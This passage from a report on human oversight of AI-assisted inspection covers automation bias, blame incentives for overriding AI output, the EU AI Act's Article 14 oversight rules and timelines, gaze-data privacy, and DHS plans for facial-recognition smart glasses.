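Periods of working without the AI can preserve an inspector's search skills and show whether they are declining, but they can also let defects through. Suppose an inspector misses 20% of defects alone and 2% with the AI. Working alone one day in ten would raise the average miss rate from 2% to 3.8%. The organisation can prevent most of these extra misses by keeping the AI running on those days but hiding its marks until the inspector has judged each batch, then showing them before any parts leave the factory.

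Training should include examples of the machine's mistakes, especially defects it failed to mark, and inspectors should be shown the right answer after each one. A lecture about automation bias is unlikely to be enough, because instructions and warnings had little effect in Parasuraman and Manzey's review and Sandia's letter searches. Experiencing errors may work better, as the early fall in trust in Rejc's study suggests. But a course full of errors could teach inspectors to reject good advice. The trainer should tell them how common errors are in normal work and retest them some months later.

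The case for rotating inspectors is mostly theoretical. An inspector who alternates between searching unmarked items and judging marked ones spends less time passively supervising the machine. Rotating inspectors between bridges brings in someone who has not already dismissed a faint line as harmless, but that person may miss a change that a regular inspector would recognise. An organisation could compare rotation schedules in seeded tests before adopting one.

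Throughput targets need the same kind of test. Managers could raise the target for some teams and keep the new pace only if the catch rate does not fall. If they measure only the number of items completed, faster work will look like an improvement even when inspectors have stopped checking.

### Who takes the blame for a wrong override

In *Field Judgment in the Age of AI*, a boiler inspector's account of using AI in the field, Hamilton (2026) points out that AI carries no liability and does not sign reports, so the inspector remains accountable. This gives inspectors a reason to check the AI's advice, but it can also lead them to follow it, because they can blame the software if they accept a wrong all-clear but not if they stop a production line over a sound part.

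A self-interested inspector will override the machine only if:

Chance that the machine is wrong > blame for a wrong override ÷ (blame for a wrong override + blame for a wrong acceptance)

If inspectors are blamed twice as much for a wrong override as for a wrong acceptance, they have reason to override only when they are more than 67% sure that the machine is wrong. But if missing a defect is 100 times as harmful as rejecting a sound item, the organisation should want them to override when the chance of a defect is only about 1%. Blame can therefore lead a sensible inspector to accept risks that the organisation would not.

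Under a fairer rule, managers would judge an inspector's decision by the evidence available at the time and treat reasonable overrides as part of the job, even when the machine turns out to be right. They would also have to investigate cases where an inspector wrongly accepted the machine's output as seriously as cases where an inspector wrongly overrode it. If the inspector missed a crack because the schedule left no time to look, the person who set the schedule shares responsibility.

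### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires AI systems that it classes as high-risk to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively, according to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop the system safely. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias.

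Laux and Ruschemeier believe that this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They see a mismatch because the awareness duty falls on the provider, while the bias occurs in the workplace of the deployer, the organisation using the system. Deployers have a separate duty to assign oversight to people with the necessary skills and competence. A provider might also try to meet its duty with a simple warning, but Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the law should require measures that reduce the bias.

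Proving a breach would be difficult. One wrong decision does not show that an inspector was biased, and often nobody knows what the right decision was. Seeded tests could help with both problems by supplying many cases with known answers, but Article 14 does not require such tests or set a minimum catch rate. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the researcher Johannes Walter warns that too many people treat human oversight as a panacea.

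Article 14 was not yet binding in December 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed the main high-risk rules:

| Type of system | When the rules apply |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as some biometric and critical infrastructure systems | 2 December 2027 |
| Products, or safety components of products, covered by the laws in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
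| Systems already in use before the relevant date | Only after a significant design change |
| Existing systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030, even without a design change |

Employers already have a duty to support AI literacy among their staff, but the same regulation weakened it. They must take steps to develop their staff's knowledge but do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

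### Which inspection tools count as high-risk

Many factory inspection tools will probably fall outside the high-risk category. According to the 2026 regulation's preamble, software used only for non-safety aspects of quality control, such as finding scratches on a phone case, has no safety function. AI safety components in machinery will come under separate machinery rules, which the Commission must update with equivalent requirements that apply by 2 August 2028.

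For bridges, the closest guidance is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026). Examples in the Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* treat a system that recognises heavy objects on vulnerable bridges as high-risk, because its failure could leave people on a bridge that is about to collapse. Predictive maintenance is not classed as high-risk because it is one precaution among several. Software that checks photographs of newly installed electricity meters and recommends corrections to a worker is not classed as high-risk either.

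A headset that marks cracks during routine inspections does not exactly match any of these examples. It resembles predictive maintenance as long as inspectors still search the whole bridge themselves. If they start checking only the marks, safety depends much more on the software, even though its stated purpose has not changed. The Act's definition of a safety component also includes parts whose failure endangers people, so a provider may not be able to avoid the high-risk rules just by calling the tool an assistant.

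Baggage screening comes under aviation security law. The European Commission's *Article 102* requires officials to take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when they write rules for AI in security equipment, so those requirements apply to airports only indirectly. By contrast, the Act's own high-risk list includes AI used to identify people for border control, except to check travel documents.

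### Gaze data and worker monitoring

In the EU, a gaze recording linked to a particular inspector is personal data. The 2026 regulation confirms that data protection law still applies alongside the AI Act. Under data protection law, the employer must have a legal basis for recording gaze, tell the inspector the purpose of the recording and collect only the data needed for that purpose. Consent is a weak basis because an employee may not feel free to refuse.

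How the employer uses the data also matters under the AI Act. A coverage map that shows an inspector which welds they have skipped, and is then deleted, is mainly a work aid. If AI uses the same recording to evaluate the inspector's performance, it could fall within the Act's high-risk category for employment. When the rules for that category apply in December 2027, employers will have to inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system.

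According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the EU AI Act prohibits emotion recognition in the workplace, except for medical and safety purposes. Software that tried to detect anger from an inspector's eyes could fall under this ban. However, the draft guidelines place purely physical states such as fatigue outside the high-risk biometrics category, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*. An employer using a fatigue detector would still have to follow data protection law.

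### Smart glasses for US immigration agents

The US Department of Homeland Security wants to develop smart glasses for agents who inspect people rather than objects. Its budget request for fiscal year 2027 includes $7.5 million for a programme to strengthen its ability to "encounter, transport, detain, and remove" people who are in the country unlawfully (Gioino, 2026, *DHS wants to build AI smart glasses using the facial recognition tech*). The glasses are only part of that programme. According to Biometric Update's *Smart glasses and the new DHS surveillance budget*, the request includes plans for a working prototype that fiscal year that "enables biometric identification of illegal aliens" and gives agents information in real time.

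In FedScoop's *White House pressing ICE for updates on wearable identity verification technology*, Matthew Elliston, an assistant director at Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), says that the agency was still looking for a vendor and that the White House wanted weekly updates on the plan. The target date is September 2027, but a department spokesperson said the department had not committed any funds to smart glasses.

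Other details come from less direct sources. An unnamed official told 404 Media that the glasses would "supplement" Mobile Fortify, a face recognition phone app that agents already use (*ICE Plans to Develop Own Smart Glasses*). Klippenstein writes in *ICE Glasses* that the glasses will identify people from a distance and may use the way a person walks, which goes beyond the quoted budget text. Gioino reports that agents have worn Meta's consumer glasses during operations in at least six states. In August, Bell (2026) reported that ICE agents are not allowed to wear Meta glasses on duty (*ICE agents can't wear Meta glasses while they work, official memo warns*).

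A face-match alert would be hard to check. Suppose the glasses scan 10,000 faces, including those of ten people the agency is looking for. If the software recognises nine of the ten and wrongly matches 0.2% of everyone else, it will produce nine correct alerts and about 20 false ones, so only 31% of the alerts will be right. The false ones will be hard to reject because the software has picked people who resemble someone in the database, much like the look-alike blocks in Warden and colleagues' headset experiment.

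The agent would have to compare a moving face with a small photograph while watching the person's hands and the street. Even without a display, experienced police officers can miss a gun in plain view. A correct match would establish only who the person is, and the records used to decide whether they are in the country lawfully could be wrong or out of date.

An agent could look for independent evidence by asking for a document or by taking fingerprints, which Mobile Fortify can already capture without contact. But either check means stopping the person, so a false alert does some harm even if the agent soon discovers the mistake. For remote biometric identification, Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police and border authorities where it would be disproportionate,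 and it does not bind US agents. Two people could also make the same mistake if they both rely on the same poor photograph.

The department says it aims to help officers in the field, and its spokesperson said privacy officials and lawyers take part in discussions about such technology. Biometric Update's *ICE smart glasses plan points to broader DHS push* describes the benefits supporters expect, including faster identification, less fraud and better coordination between agencies.

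In a letter released in May by Senator Markey's office (2026), ten senators asked the department to abandon the plan. They argued that agents could scan thousands of faces a day without people knowing, wrongly detain citizens and identify protesters. They also asked for any privacy assessments and for evidence on misidentification. When FedScoop asked whether the department had done a privacy assessment, the spokesperson did not answer directly.

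Before deploying the glasses, the department could use seeded tests with volunteers to measure how many false matches agents catch and how long they take. Good results would help answer the objection about misidentification, but not the objection to secret scanning, which would apply even if every match were correct.
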